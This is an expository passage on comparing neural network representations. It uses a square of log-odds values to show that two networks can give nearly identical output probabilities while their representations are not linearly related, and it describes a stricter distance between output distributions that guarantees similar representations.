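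A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network chooses among three outputs, A, B and C, and its representation consists of the log-odds of B and of C against A. For four inputs, let these be $(-20,-20)$, $(-21,-20)$, $(-21,-21)$ and $(-20,-21)$, the corners of a square. A second network has the same representations, but with those of the second and third inputs swapped. No linear map, even with a constant added, turns the first network's representations into the second's, because such a map would keep opposite corners opposite. But both networks choose A almost every time, and their output probabilities never differ by more than two billionths.

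The problem comes from comparing the logarithms of probabilities, which can differ greatly even when both probabilities are tiny. Cifuentes's stability theorem for linear models compares states through the probabilities themselves, which hardly change here. Nielsen and colleagues instead defined a stricter distance between output distributions that guarantees similar representations when it is small. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and also had more similar representations.
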